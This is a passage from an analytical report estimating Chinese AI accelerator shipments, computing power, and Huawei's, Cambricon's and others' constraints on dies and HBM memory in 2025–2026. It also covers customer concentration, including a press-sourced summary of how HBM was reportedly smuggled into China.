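| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 666 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1,519 | 0.76–0.81 |
| T-Head | 0.15 | 297 | 0.15–0.32 |
| Kunlunxin | 0.13 | 255 | – |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 513 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Nvidia H20, for comparison | 0.15 | 296 | 0.15 |

The 910B's range covers the chip's several versions. The 910C's range is narrower but depends on an assumed 8-bit speed. ChinaTalk's ratio is near the bottom of that range, while Xu's figure for a system of 384 chips works out to 0.79 per chip.

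Cambricon's ratio matches the 512 trillion operations per second that Epoch AI uses for the Siyuan 590. If the slide attributed to the company's co-founder is right, the ratio should be 0.35, about a third higher.

T-Head's ratio is less reliable because it is almost identical to the H20's, so ChinaTalk may have based it on the industry's comparison of the two chips rather than on a specification. The upper end of Caixin Global's description is Nvidia's A800, which has a ratio of 0.32, so the true ratio could be up to twice ChinaTalk's figure.

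The ratio for Kunlunxin is the least certain. The implied speed is close to 256 trillion, a typical round number for a chip specification, but ChinaTalk does not identify the model. If the number is for an older Kunlun chip, it probably understates the P800's speed.

ChinaTalk itself doubts whether Chinese chips deliver what their makers promise.

### Computing power shipped in 2025

The next table applies the ratios to IDC's unit counts. With an assumed mix of one 910B for every three 910Cs, Huawei's total is 203,000 × 0.336 + 609,000 × 0.768, or about 536,000 H100-equivalents.

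| Supplier | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of the four suppliers' units | Share of their computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 536,000 | 62% | 86% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 40,000 | 20% | 6% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 15,000 | 9% | 2% |
| Total | 1,309,000 | 621,000 | 100% | 100% |

T-Head shipped about a third as many units as Huawei but only about 7% as much computing power. Using the estimate of 110,000 accelerators instead of IDC's 116,000 would lower Cambricon's total to about 28,500.

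Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. ChinaTalk took its Huawei data from Epoch, so this estimate doesn't independently support the 536,000 figure. The range is still useful because it reflects uncertainty in both the number of chips and their speed.

The disputed mix of 910Bs and 910Cs changes Huawei's total much more than its share:

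| 910Bs | 910Cs | Huawei's H100-equivalents | Share of the four suppliers' computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162,000 | 650,000 | 553,000 | 87% |
| 203,000 | 609,000 | 536,000 | 86% |
| 406,000 | 406,000 | 448,000 | 84% |
| 512,000 | 300,000 | 402,000 | 83% |
| 812,000 | 0 | 273,000 | 76% |

The last row is unrealistic, since Huawei certainly shipped some 910Cs, but it shows that Huawei would lead by a wide margin even without its best chip, because the 910B has a higher ratio than any of the other three suppliers' chips.

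Errors in the other ratios could matter more. Huawei's share would be about 72% if it shipped only 300,000 910Cs, T-Head's chip were as fast as an A800, the Siyuan 590 had the highest of its published speeds, and Kunlunxin's chips averaged 0.26. These four assumptions are unlikely to all be right, so a share of roughly 80% to 87% is a reasonable estimate.

ChinaTalk's totals also imply ratios for the smaller suppliers: 0.24 for MetaX, 0.19 for Enflame and Biren, 0.18 for Iluvatar CoreX, 0.17 for Hygon and 0.15 for Moore Threads. With these ratios, and an average of 0.18 for the companies Reuters did not name, the smaller suppliers' 341,000 units add about 64,000 H100-equivalents, which brings the total for all Chinese suppliers to about 685,000. Huawei accounted for 78% of that total, compared with 49% of the units.

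According to Epoch AI, the companies in its database sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025. The Chinese suppliers' 685,000 would be less than 7% of that.

Nvidia's 2.2 million units cannot be converted in the same way without knowing which products they were. The nearest comparison uses ChinaTalk's estimates. All the H20s that Nvidia had sold to China by April 2025, including some sold in 2024, equal about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the median estimate of 312,000 for chips smuggled in during 2025 gives about 536,000, the same as Huawei's total for the year.

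Conversion will also matter for judging growth in 2026, because Huawei is moving to chips with less computing power than the 910C. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million units, 88% more than its estimate for 2025. It expects their total computing power to be 880,000 H100-equivalents, an increase of only 66%.

### Kunlunxin, Cambricon and the effect of memory

IDC counted about 116,000 units each for Kunlunxin and Cambricon, but Cambricon's units convert to twice as much computing power. This gap depends almost entirely on the doubtful ratio of 0.13 used for Kunlunxin's chips. If they averaged 0.26, the two companies would be equal. Cambricon therefore probably shipped more computing power, but the twofold lead is less certain.

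Kunlunxin and Cambricon could still tie on memory capacity or on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, but the sources lack the figures to check. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has 80 GB, so the companies would tie on capacity if Kunlunxin's chips also averaged 80 GB, but ChinaTalk gives no memory figures for Kunlunxin's chips. Comparing bandwidth would require figures for both companies' chips, and Epoch AI lists none for the Siyuan 590.

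The other suppliers compare differently on memory capacity than on arithmetic speed. Memory capacity determines how large a model fits on a given number of chips and how many conversations the chips can handle at once.

| Supplier | Memory per chip | Total memory shipped | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 64 GB (910B), 128 GB (910C) | 91 million GB | 536,000 |
| T-Head | 96 GB | 25 million GB | 40,000 |
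| Cambricon | 80 GB | 9 million GB | 30,000 |

T-Head shipped 28% as much memory as Huawei but only 7% as much computing power. If Alibaba mainly uses the chips to serve models, their H100-equivalent total probably understates their value, as it does for the H20. The size of the understatement depends on the speed of T-Head's older HBM2e memory.

Huawei's chips also compare better with the H100 on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. A 910B has 48% of the H100's bandwidth and a 910C has 97%. If Huawei shipped one 910B for every three 910Cs, its 812,000 units had as much memory bandwidth as about 689,000 H100s, or about 591,000 if it shipped equal numbers of each.

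### Measured performance

According to Blablová and Rahman, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tested the 910C and found that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They do not say which model or task DeepSeek used. McGuire cites the same result but later describes the H100 as "60 percent better". If the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's performance, the H100 is about 67% better.

The 60% is well below the 77% that the specifications imply. The shortfall more likely came from software, or from communication between chips or between the 910C's two dies, than from slow memory or slow matrix multiplication. The 910C and the H100 have nearly the same memory bandwidth. In matrix multiplication, a 910C die reached 77% to 83% of its peak speed in the CloudMatrix384 tests, while the H100 reached 70% to 75% of its own in tests that Blablová and Rahman cite. The two sets of tests used different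 number formats, but they suggest that the 910C should come closer to the H100 than 60%.

If every Ascend chip falls short of its specifications by as much as the 910C did in DeepSeek's test, Huawei's total falls from 536,000 H100-equivalents to about 419,000. That would still be 83% of the four suppliers' combined total, even if the other three companies' chips performed as well as their ratios suggest, which is doubtful.

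More detailed results exist for the Ascend 950DT, a 2026 chip that is not in IDC's 2025 figures. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's B200, using values that a columnist read off charts published by DeepSeek. Both chips ran the same DeepSeek model with the same settings, which included 64 cards and a context of about 130,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can take into account. The table shows how fast each card generated text:

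| Users served at once per card | Ascend 950DT (tokens per second) | Nvidia B200 (tokens per second) | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Ascend processed prompts at about 37% of the B200's speed at all three loads tested. Its rated 8-bit speed is only 18% of the B200's, and its memory bandwidth is half. With few users, neither chip comes near its limits, so the B200's extra power goes unused, but the gap in output widens as the load grows. The columnist infers from the speed of DeepSeek's live service that it handles around 64 users per card, a load at which the Ascend delivers 47% of the B200's output, but DeepSeek has not published its actual load.

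The specifications are uncertain. TMTPost gives the Ascend 950DT's 8-bit speed as 804 trillion operations per second, while Epoch AI gives 1,000 trillion. At the higher figure, the chip's speed on paper would be 22% of the B200's, still well below every measured result.

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* gives a modeled estimate that one Nvidia B300 is equivalent to roughly three to five Ascend chips for inference. The B300's rated 4-bit speed is nearly seven times that of the Ascend 950, according to Epoch AI's comparison.

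So peak arithmetic overstated the 910C's performance in DeepSeek's test and understated the 950DT's. No single correction factor would fix both errors. The 950DT's results should not be applied to the chips of 2025, because the 950DT has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than the 910C, and DeepSeek had more time to adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

Training has been harder for Huawei than inference. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch still considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are more positive and call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They wrote after DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its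 software tools on 30 September 2026.

Better software could also make the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 more useful than they were on delivery. But these older chips may not get all of the improvements, because they lack hardware support for a style of program that is common on Nvidia's chips and that the Ascend 950 generation can run.

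## How much each supplier could make

In 2025 Huawei drew heavily on a stock of foreign dies and memory, so its 812,000 shipments are a poor measure of what Chinese plants can make in a year.

### The calculation

The number of packages a supplier can start in a year is the smaller of two figures:

- **Logic limit:** wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package
- **Memory limit:** memory stacks available ÷ stacks per package

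The number of finished chips is the smaller figure multiplied by the packaging yield (the share of packages that work). Packaging plant capacity could be a third limit, but none of the estimates below includes a figure for it.

We use Huawei's Ascend 910C as an example because Epoch AI gives the area of its logic dies, about 665 square millimeters each. The usual approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer is πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The second term corrects for the space lost at the edge, because rectangular dies don't fill a round wafer. A 300-millimeter wafer therefore has room for about 106 − 26 = 80 of these dies.

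The example assumes 10,000 wafers a month, a die yield of 20% and a packaging yield of 80%. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* reports that die yield for Cambricon's main chips; Huawei's may be different. The packaging yield is the one Epoch AI assumes for Huawei.

1. 10,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies = 9.6 million dies, good and bad.
2. At a 20% yield, 1.92 million of them work.
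3. Two dies per package make 960,000 packages.
4. At 16 GB per stack, a 910C with 128 GB needs eight stacks, so the packages need 7.7 million stacks.
5. If Huawei has that much memory, 80% of the packages work, which gives 768,000 finished chips.

The result changes in proportion to the die yield:

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | 910Cs per year from 10,000 wafers a month | Memory stacks needed |
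|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 770,000 | 7.7 million |
| 30% | 24 | 1.15 million | 11.5 million |
| 50% | 40 | 1.92 million | 19.2 million |

The formula can also be used to find mistakes in published figures. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers hold at most 1.6 million working dies, so they must mean per year. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the output as several million a year.

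### Huawei's stock of foreign parts

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC before the supply ended, according to Patel and colleagues. Those dies could have covered every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. With one 910B for every three 910Cs, the 812,000 units shipped in 2025 contain about 1.42 million dies. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed about 1.78 million dies to make them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 units in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, which adds roughly 0.6 to 0.9 million dies. The total is at most about 2.7 million, so the shipments alone don't prove that SMIC made any Ascend dies.

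Limited physical evidence supports this. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* reports that the memory was HBM2E from both Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer product. That fits a stockpile better than a continuing supply, but a few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs had foreign dies.

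China's stock of memory was larger. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced its controls, and the deadline for full compliance. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million after packaging losses.

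Epoch AI works out how much of this Huawei had left at the end of 2025:

1. Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. The 80% is an assumption.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With packaging losses, they used about 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

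Epoch adds 150,000 chips because smuggled memory may have gone into some of the 2025 production, leaving part of the stock unused. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

By this account, Huawei used up almost three-quarters of its stock in little more than a year. Packaging failures made this worse, because each failed 910C can waste two good dies and eight memory stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have lost about 1.4 million stacks to failures while finishing 812,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, to produce only about 2 million stacks in all of 2026.

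They therefore think memory, rather than logic, limits Huawei. They also cite trade talks in which China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

### How many dies SMIC can make

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the 2025 figure conservative. In August 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026, a much faster increase than Patel and colleagues project.

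At a 20% yield, 45,000 wafers a month would produce 8.6 million good dies of the 910C's size in a year. SMIC can't use all that capacity for Ascends, because it also makes smartphone chips, including Huawei's Kirin line. Patel and colleagues write that only a small share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascends in 2025, because small phone chips have better yields and made more business sense. They still expected SMIC to make "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" that year. McGuire reads this as 1.5 million dies. If they meant enough dies to complete that many chips, the total would be about 2.5 million.

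According to 3DTested, JP Morgan's analysts were far more cautious, expecting Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese plants in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. The 2025 dies would be enough for only about 250,000 finished 910Cs.

Both estimates could fit a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month. At a 20% yield, the dies JP Morgan estimates for 2025 would take about 3,300 wafers a month, or 7% of that capacity. The estimates may therefore differ mainly in how many wafers they assume SMIC gives Huawei and how many dies on them work, neither of which is public.

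JP Morgan looks too cautious in the one case that can be checked against company accounts. It expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, but Cambricon produced 127,673 chips and boards that year, and all but a few thousand were probably data center accelerators. Unless Cambricon had a large stock of dies made earlier or by another foundry, JP Morgan's estimate was too low by a factor of about four. Its estimate for Huawei could also be too low, though an error about one customer doesn't necessarily apply to another.

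McGuire, the most skeptical, notes that Huawei's chips for 2026 have weaker specifications than the 910C, and suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies. Epoch AI has a less drastic explanation for the weaker chips, which is that Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters, probably to improve yields once it had to rely on SMIC.

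The gain from smaller dies is large. A 20% yield at 665 square millimeters implies about 0.24 defects per square centimeter. At the same density, 38% of the 400-square-millimeter dies would work, and a wafer has room for about 143 of them:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at the same defect density | 20% | 38% |
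| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 54 |
| Two-die packages started per wafer | 8 | 27 |

SMIC makes the 950's dies with a newer process, which Epoch AI calls N+3, and its defect density may be higher. Even so, the defect density would have to be much higher before Huawei's output fell back to eight packages per wafer.

SMIC's long production time also affects any forecast. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes six months from starting a wafer to finishing a die, and that packaging and assembly take two more. TSMC needs 90 to 100 days for wafers of a similar generation. If the eight-month total is right, the SMIC dies in chips shipped in 2025 came from wafers started between about May 2024 and April 2025. SMIC had less capacity in that period than the 45,000 it reached at the end of 2025.

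Huawei may also get its own supply. TrendForce describes three new plants intended for Huawei, which together could have more capacity than SMIC's comparable lines. Huawei denies planning its own chip plants, while Patel and colleagues believe it owns and operates some of them. Whoever owns them, new plants for Huawei would free up SMIC capacity for Cambricon and other designers.

### T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon

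SMIC makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590, but the foundry for T-Head's Zhenwu 810E and Kunlunxin's P800 is less clear. 3DTested writes that virtually all Chinese accelerator designers have used TSMC at some point, but it does not mention T-Head or Kunlunxin. Past use of TSMC also would not show who made their 2025 chips.

The next table estimates how much of SMIC's capacity each supplier would have needed if SMIC had made all its dies. It assumes 16 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield for every supplier. It also assumes that every chip except the 910C has a single die, though this is a guess for T-Head and Kunlunxin. The last column compares the result with SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025.

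| Supplier | Finished chips in 2025 | Wafers per month needed | Share of 45,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 9,300 | 21% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 1,700 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 760 | 2% |
| Cambricon | 110,000 | 720 | 2% |

The four together would have needed less than 30% of the capacity, even at a poor yield and with no TSMC dies. This supports Patel and colleagues' view that logic dies don't have to be scarce. But a supplier may not get the share it needs. TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that intense competition for SMIC's N+2 process, its 7-nanometer line, could sharply limit Cambricon's growth in 2026.

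It is easier to infer where the memory came from than which foundry made the chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. T-Head's chip has 96 GB of HBM and Cambricon's has 80 GB, so nearly all the memory in their 2025 chips must have been foreign. It is unknown whether they bought it before the controls or got it through intermediaries afterward.

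T-Head's and Cambricon's needs also cast doubt on how Epoch AI divides the stock. At 16 GB per stack, T-Head's 265,000 chips would have used about 2 million stacks, including packaging losses, and Cambricon's 110,000 about 0.7 million. Together, that is slightly more than the 2.6 million Epoch leaves for all Chinese designers except Huawei, and it excludes Kunlunxin, the smaller suppliers and any part of the stock used in 2024. Either the other designers had additional sources or Huawei got less than 80% of the stock. For every million stacks that went to other designers instead, Huawei could make about 100,000 fewer 910Cs in 2026.

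The following table sets out what is known about the origin of each supplier's 2025 chips.

| Supplier | Foundry | Logic dies from a foreign stock | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | TSMC and probably SMIC; split unknown | Yes, from more than 2.9 million TSMC dies | Samsung and SK Hynix HBM2E, largely from stock |
| T-Head | Unknown | Unknown | HBM2e, almost certainly foreign; maker unknown |
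| Kunlunxin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cambricon | SMIC | Unknown | HBM, almost certainly foreign; maker unknown |

### Targets for 2026 and progress so far

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch AI. About half would be 950PRs, based on two insiders' figure of around 750,000 planned units, which RTHK (2026) reported in March. Cambricon's target is about 500,000 accelerators, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The other 200,000 or more are unidentified.

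| | Target for 2026 | First half, per IDC | Needed in second half | Second half compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 572,000 | 928,000 | 1.6 times |
| Cambricon, all accelerators | 500,000 | 90,000–100,000 | 400,000–410,000 | 4 to 4.6 times |
| Cambricon, Siyuan 590 and 690 only | 300,000 | at most 100,000 | at least 200,000 | at least 2 times |

On these numbers, Huawei could meet its target, because the 950PR entered mass production only in the spring and contributed little to the first half. Cambricon's 500,000 looks out of reach, since even JP Morgan's forecast of 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC would require a second half at least twice as strong as the first. Production takes eight months, so the wafers for nearly all of 2026's chips had to be started by about April, and extra SMIC capacity in the autumn will come too late to help either company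 this year.

There are no comparable unit targets for T-Head and Kunlunxin. TrendForce expects total shipments of Chinese high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei's target is 85% above IDC's figure for 2025, which implies almost the same growth.

Huawei shipped almost 600,000 chips in the first half of 2026, already more than one prominent forecast for the whole year. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected its output to fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026, assuming no smuggling, because CXMT could supply only enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei probably exceeded the forecast partly by designing around the shortage. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type that CXMT already makes in large numbers.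 Patel and colleagues had dismissed that option as unsuitable for leading models. Leftover stock and smuggled memory presumably made up the rest.

Epoch AI's own estimate for 2026, also 1.5 million, divides the chips by where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
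| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

IDC's first-half figure has no public breakdown by chip. If Huawei had already shipped all 430,000 of the 910Cs by June, only 142,000 of the 572,000 would have been 950PRs, and 608,000 would remain for the second half.

The 950DT is the least certain part of the estimate, and most of the news since the summer has been bad for it. Each chip needs four stacks of advanced HBM, so making 240,000 finished chips would take about 1.2 million stacks, allowing for packaging losses. The Information reported in August, in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a suitable type. Hess (2026) wrote in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that by late October the company was reportedly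 planning to begin production even though only 20% to 30% of the output worked. Huawei ships HBM under its own brand, but Downing notes that it has not named the source.

Prices also suggest a serious shortage. In September Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than RMB 250,000 (about $37,000), 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. All four companies raised prices because of the cost of HBM. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that at its annual conference in September, Huawei admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

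In November came a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. It had also told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, despite the US export controls. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarizes the report, which came from The Information, and describes one of the routes:

1. A chip design firm has processors made that are too weak for any data center.
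2. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The export rules judge such a package by its processor, so it can go to Hong Kong.
3. Couriers carry the packages into mainland China.
4. Workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, four stacks for a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the card's new price. The Information's article relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, so it can't be used to estimate how many chips the smuggled memory supports. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

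Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 950DTs from smuggled HBM depends on the memory's price. Epoch converted the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors, which allegedly took part in smuggling, into gigabytes at $15 each. At $4,000, a 24 GB stack costs about $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors' prices rose by anywhere near that much, their revenue came from far less memory and the estimate is too high.

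Huawei's revenue forecast is another reason for caution about the total of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders already received. That works out to about $8,000 per chip if the total is 1.5 million. The 950PR costs RMB 50,000 to 70,000, or roughly $7,000 to $10,000, and the 950DT costs several times as much. The two figures are consistent only if Huawei sells few 950DTs before the end of the year, keeps many chips for its own use or receives more orders.

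No revised target for either company has turned up. Huawei could probably still ship around 1.2 million units even if it failed to make most of its planned 950DTs, because the 950PR and the 910C don't depend on new HBM. For Cambricon, a figure closer to 200,000 to 300,000 is more realistic than 500,000, because its chips need HBM and it hasn't announced any that don't.

### How much of 2025's output was repeatable

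Chinese-made memory could have supported almost no accelerator shipments in 2025, at least with that year's chip designs. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT was devoting only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of the year, and assumes that turning such wafers into finished accelerators takes five months. Once the foreign HBM stacks ran out, Huawei therefore could not have made another 812,000 910Bs and 910Cs, no matter how many dies SMIC produced.

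The 2025 shipments don't show how many logic dies each supplier could make, because TSMC's dies could have covered all the shipments. The 2026 figures are better evidence. Huawei designed the 950 for production at SMIC, and if it does ship 750,000 950PRs, they would need about 2,900 wafers a month at the yield worked out above, or around 5% of the capacity Patel and colleagues expect for 2026.

The 950PR also gives a rough measure of what Huawei can repeat without foreign memory. Its 8-bit speed is about half that of an H100. The next table compares the planned production from Chinese memory with the 2025 shipments, assuming one 910B for every three 910Cs in 2025:

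| | H100-equivalents | Share of 2025's computing power | Share of 2025's memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812,000 Ascends shipped in 2025 | 536,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 750,000 950PRs | 379,000 | 71% | 53% |
| 750,000 950PRs and 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 500,000 | 93% | 95% |

If Huawei shipped only 300,000 910Cs in 2025, its shipments that year provided about 402,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, and the 950PRs alone would nearly match that. Huawei could therefore match its 2025 unit count more easily than its computing power, and memory bandwidth would be the hardest to match. The 950PR is meant for processing users' prompts, where slow memory does the least harm, so it can't do all the work of a 910C.

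T-Head and Cambricon have kept shipping chips in 2026. Unless they have switched to other types of memory, they are still using foreign HBM, so their unit counts reflect how much HBM they can get from abroad rather than how much China can make.

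## Who bought the chips

The four largest Chinese suppliers shipped 1.31 million accelerators in 2025, and probably a quarter to a third of these went to companies in the supplier's own group. IDC counts these units like any others, but they are weaker evidence that a chip can win customers.

### What a sale proves

When Tencent buys chips from Kunlunxin, it gives money to Baidu, a competitor, so it is unlikely to buy them unless they perform well enough for the price. Baidu has other reasons to use the chips, since the profit stays in the group and its orders keep the chip unit in business. 超聚焦 (2026), in *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了*, argues that purchases by Tencent or ByteDance would validate Kunlunxin in a way that Baidu's own use does not.

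Cambricon's accounts indicate roughly how much a large user can save by designing its own chips. At Cambricon's gross margin of 55%, a Siyuan 590 sold for 58,800 yuan leaves about 32,000 yuan after production costs. Cambricon spent 1.17 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, so a company with the same budget and production costs would recover that spending on about 36,000 chips a year. Alibaba's T-Head shipped seven times that many. Alibaba could therefore save money with its own chip even if it were somewhat worse than those it could buy.

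Heavy in-house use is still evidence that a chip works. Alibaba and Baidu run services for very large numbers of people, and they suffer the consequences if the hardware fails. An outside buyer may order a few hundred cards for a trial and never run anything important on them. But in-house use doesn't show whether the chip works for customers without easy access to its designers, or what those customers would pay for it.

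Outside sales in 2025 were also an easier test than they would be in a normal market. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, according to Rui Ma, founder of Tech Buzz China, in the Associated Press article *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). A company that can't get Nvidia's chips may take whatever is available. Repeat orders would be better evidence, but of the four suppliers, only Cambricon has published anything suggesting it received them.

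### Cambricon's five large customers

Cambricon has no parent company to sell to, and none of its five largest customers in 2025 was a related party. Those five accounted for 88.66% of revenue, compared with 94.63% in 2024 and 92.36% in 2023. Cambricon does not name them but gives sales figures for four, and subtraction gives the figure for the third-largest. The table converts each amount into Siyuan 590s at the average price of 58,800 yuan.

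| Customer | Sales in 2025 | Share of revenue | Equivalent in Siyuan 590s | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.70 billion yuan | 26% | 29,000 | New |
| Second | 1.40 billion yuan | 22% | 24,000 | New |
| Third | 1.24 billion yuan | 19% | 21,000 | Long-term partner |
| Fourth | 0.76 billion yuan | 12% | 13,000 | New |
| Fifth | 0.65 billion yuan | 10% | 11,000 | New |

In 2024 Cambricon depended far more on a single buyer. Its largest customer's share that year is usually given as 79%, or about 930 million yuan. Soochow Securities analysts 陈 and 李 (2025), in *2024 年报&25Q1 季报点评*, mentioned the customer's large contribution in the title of their note.

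China's securities regulator considers a company heavily dependent on one customer if that customer provides more than 50% of its revenue, according to a filing by the AI company Intellifusion (云天励飞, 2026). The share of Cambricon's revenue from its largest customer fell from well above 50% to well below it in a year, but its sales are still concentrated in a few customers. The filing compares five companies, whose top five customers provided 73% of revenue on average in 2025. Only the data center operator Range (润泽科技) had a higher share than Cambricon.

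The four new customers spent 4.52 billion yuan, which is about 85% of Cambricon's revenue growth in 2025. This makes it harder to explain the company's rise by ByteDance alone. Many observers believe that ByteDance was the 79% customer of 2024, and 降噪NoNoise (2026), in *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？*, names it as Cambricon's big customer. But a company that dominated sales in 2024 can't be one of the new customers of 2025. If it was ByteDance, there are two possibilities:

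- ByteDance is the long-term partner in third place, and its purchases rose by about a third while Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold.
- ByteDance fell out of the top five, which means that its purchases dropped by at least 29%.

A third explanation is that ByteDance gets its chips through server makers. Cambricon includes server makers among the companies that use its products. If one of them builds Cambricon's cards into servers and sells those servers to ByteDance, Cambricon's accounts show the server maker as the customer. ByteDance could then have switched from one server maker to several and remained the main user. Cambricon combines customers under common control, but independent server makers with the same client would still appear separately.

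The fall in concentration may therefore reflect new users, new intermediaries or both. The available reporting describes the users as technology and internet companies. Caixin's *Cambricon Raises $560 Million in Fresh Capital for AI Chip Development* (2025) mentions "massive orders from domestic tech giants", and 华泰证券's *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026) attributes the growth in fourth-quarter revenue to stable shipments to internet companies.

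The share of chips bought by the state is unknown. Cambricon's customers include telecom operators and banks. Its rule for combining customers exempts companies controlled by the same state asset agency, so two state-owned telecom operators would count as two customers. Even a list of customer names would need regrouping to show how much the state bought.

Since the end of 2025, some customers have started paying in advance. 降噪NoNoise reports that Cambricon's contract liabilities, mostly money received for goods not yet delivered, rose from 0.6 million yuan in December to 396 million in the first quarter of 2026. That would pay in full for about 6,700 Siyuan 590s, or cover deposits on many more. Buyers who pay early want the chips badly, though perhaps only because they can't get anything better. ByteDance is also developing its own chip, which could eventually reduce its orders, according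 to the same article.

### Kunlunxin's sales outside Baidu

Without a public prospectus from Kunlunxin, press reports are the only guide to how much it depends on Baidu. They put the share of outside customers at either about 40% or more than half:

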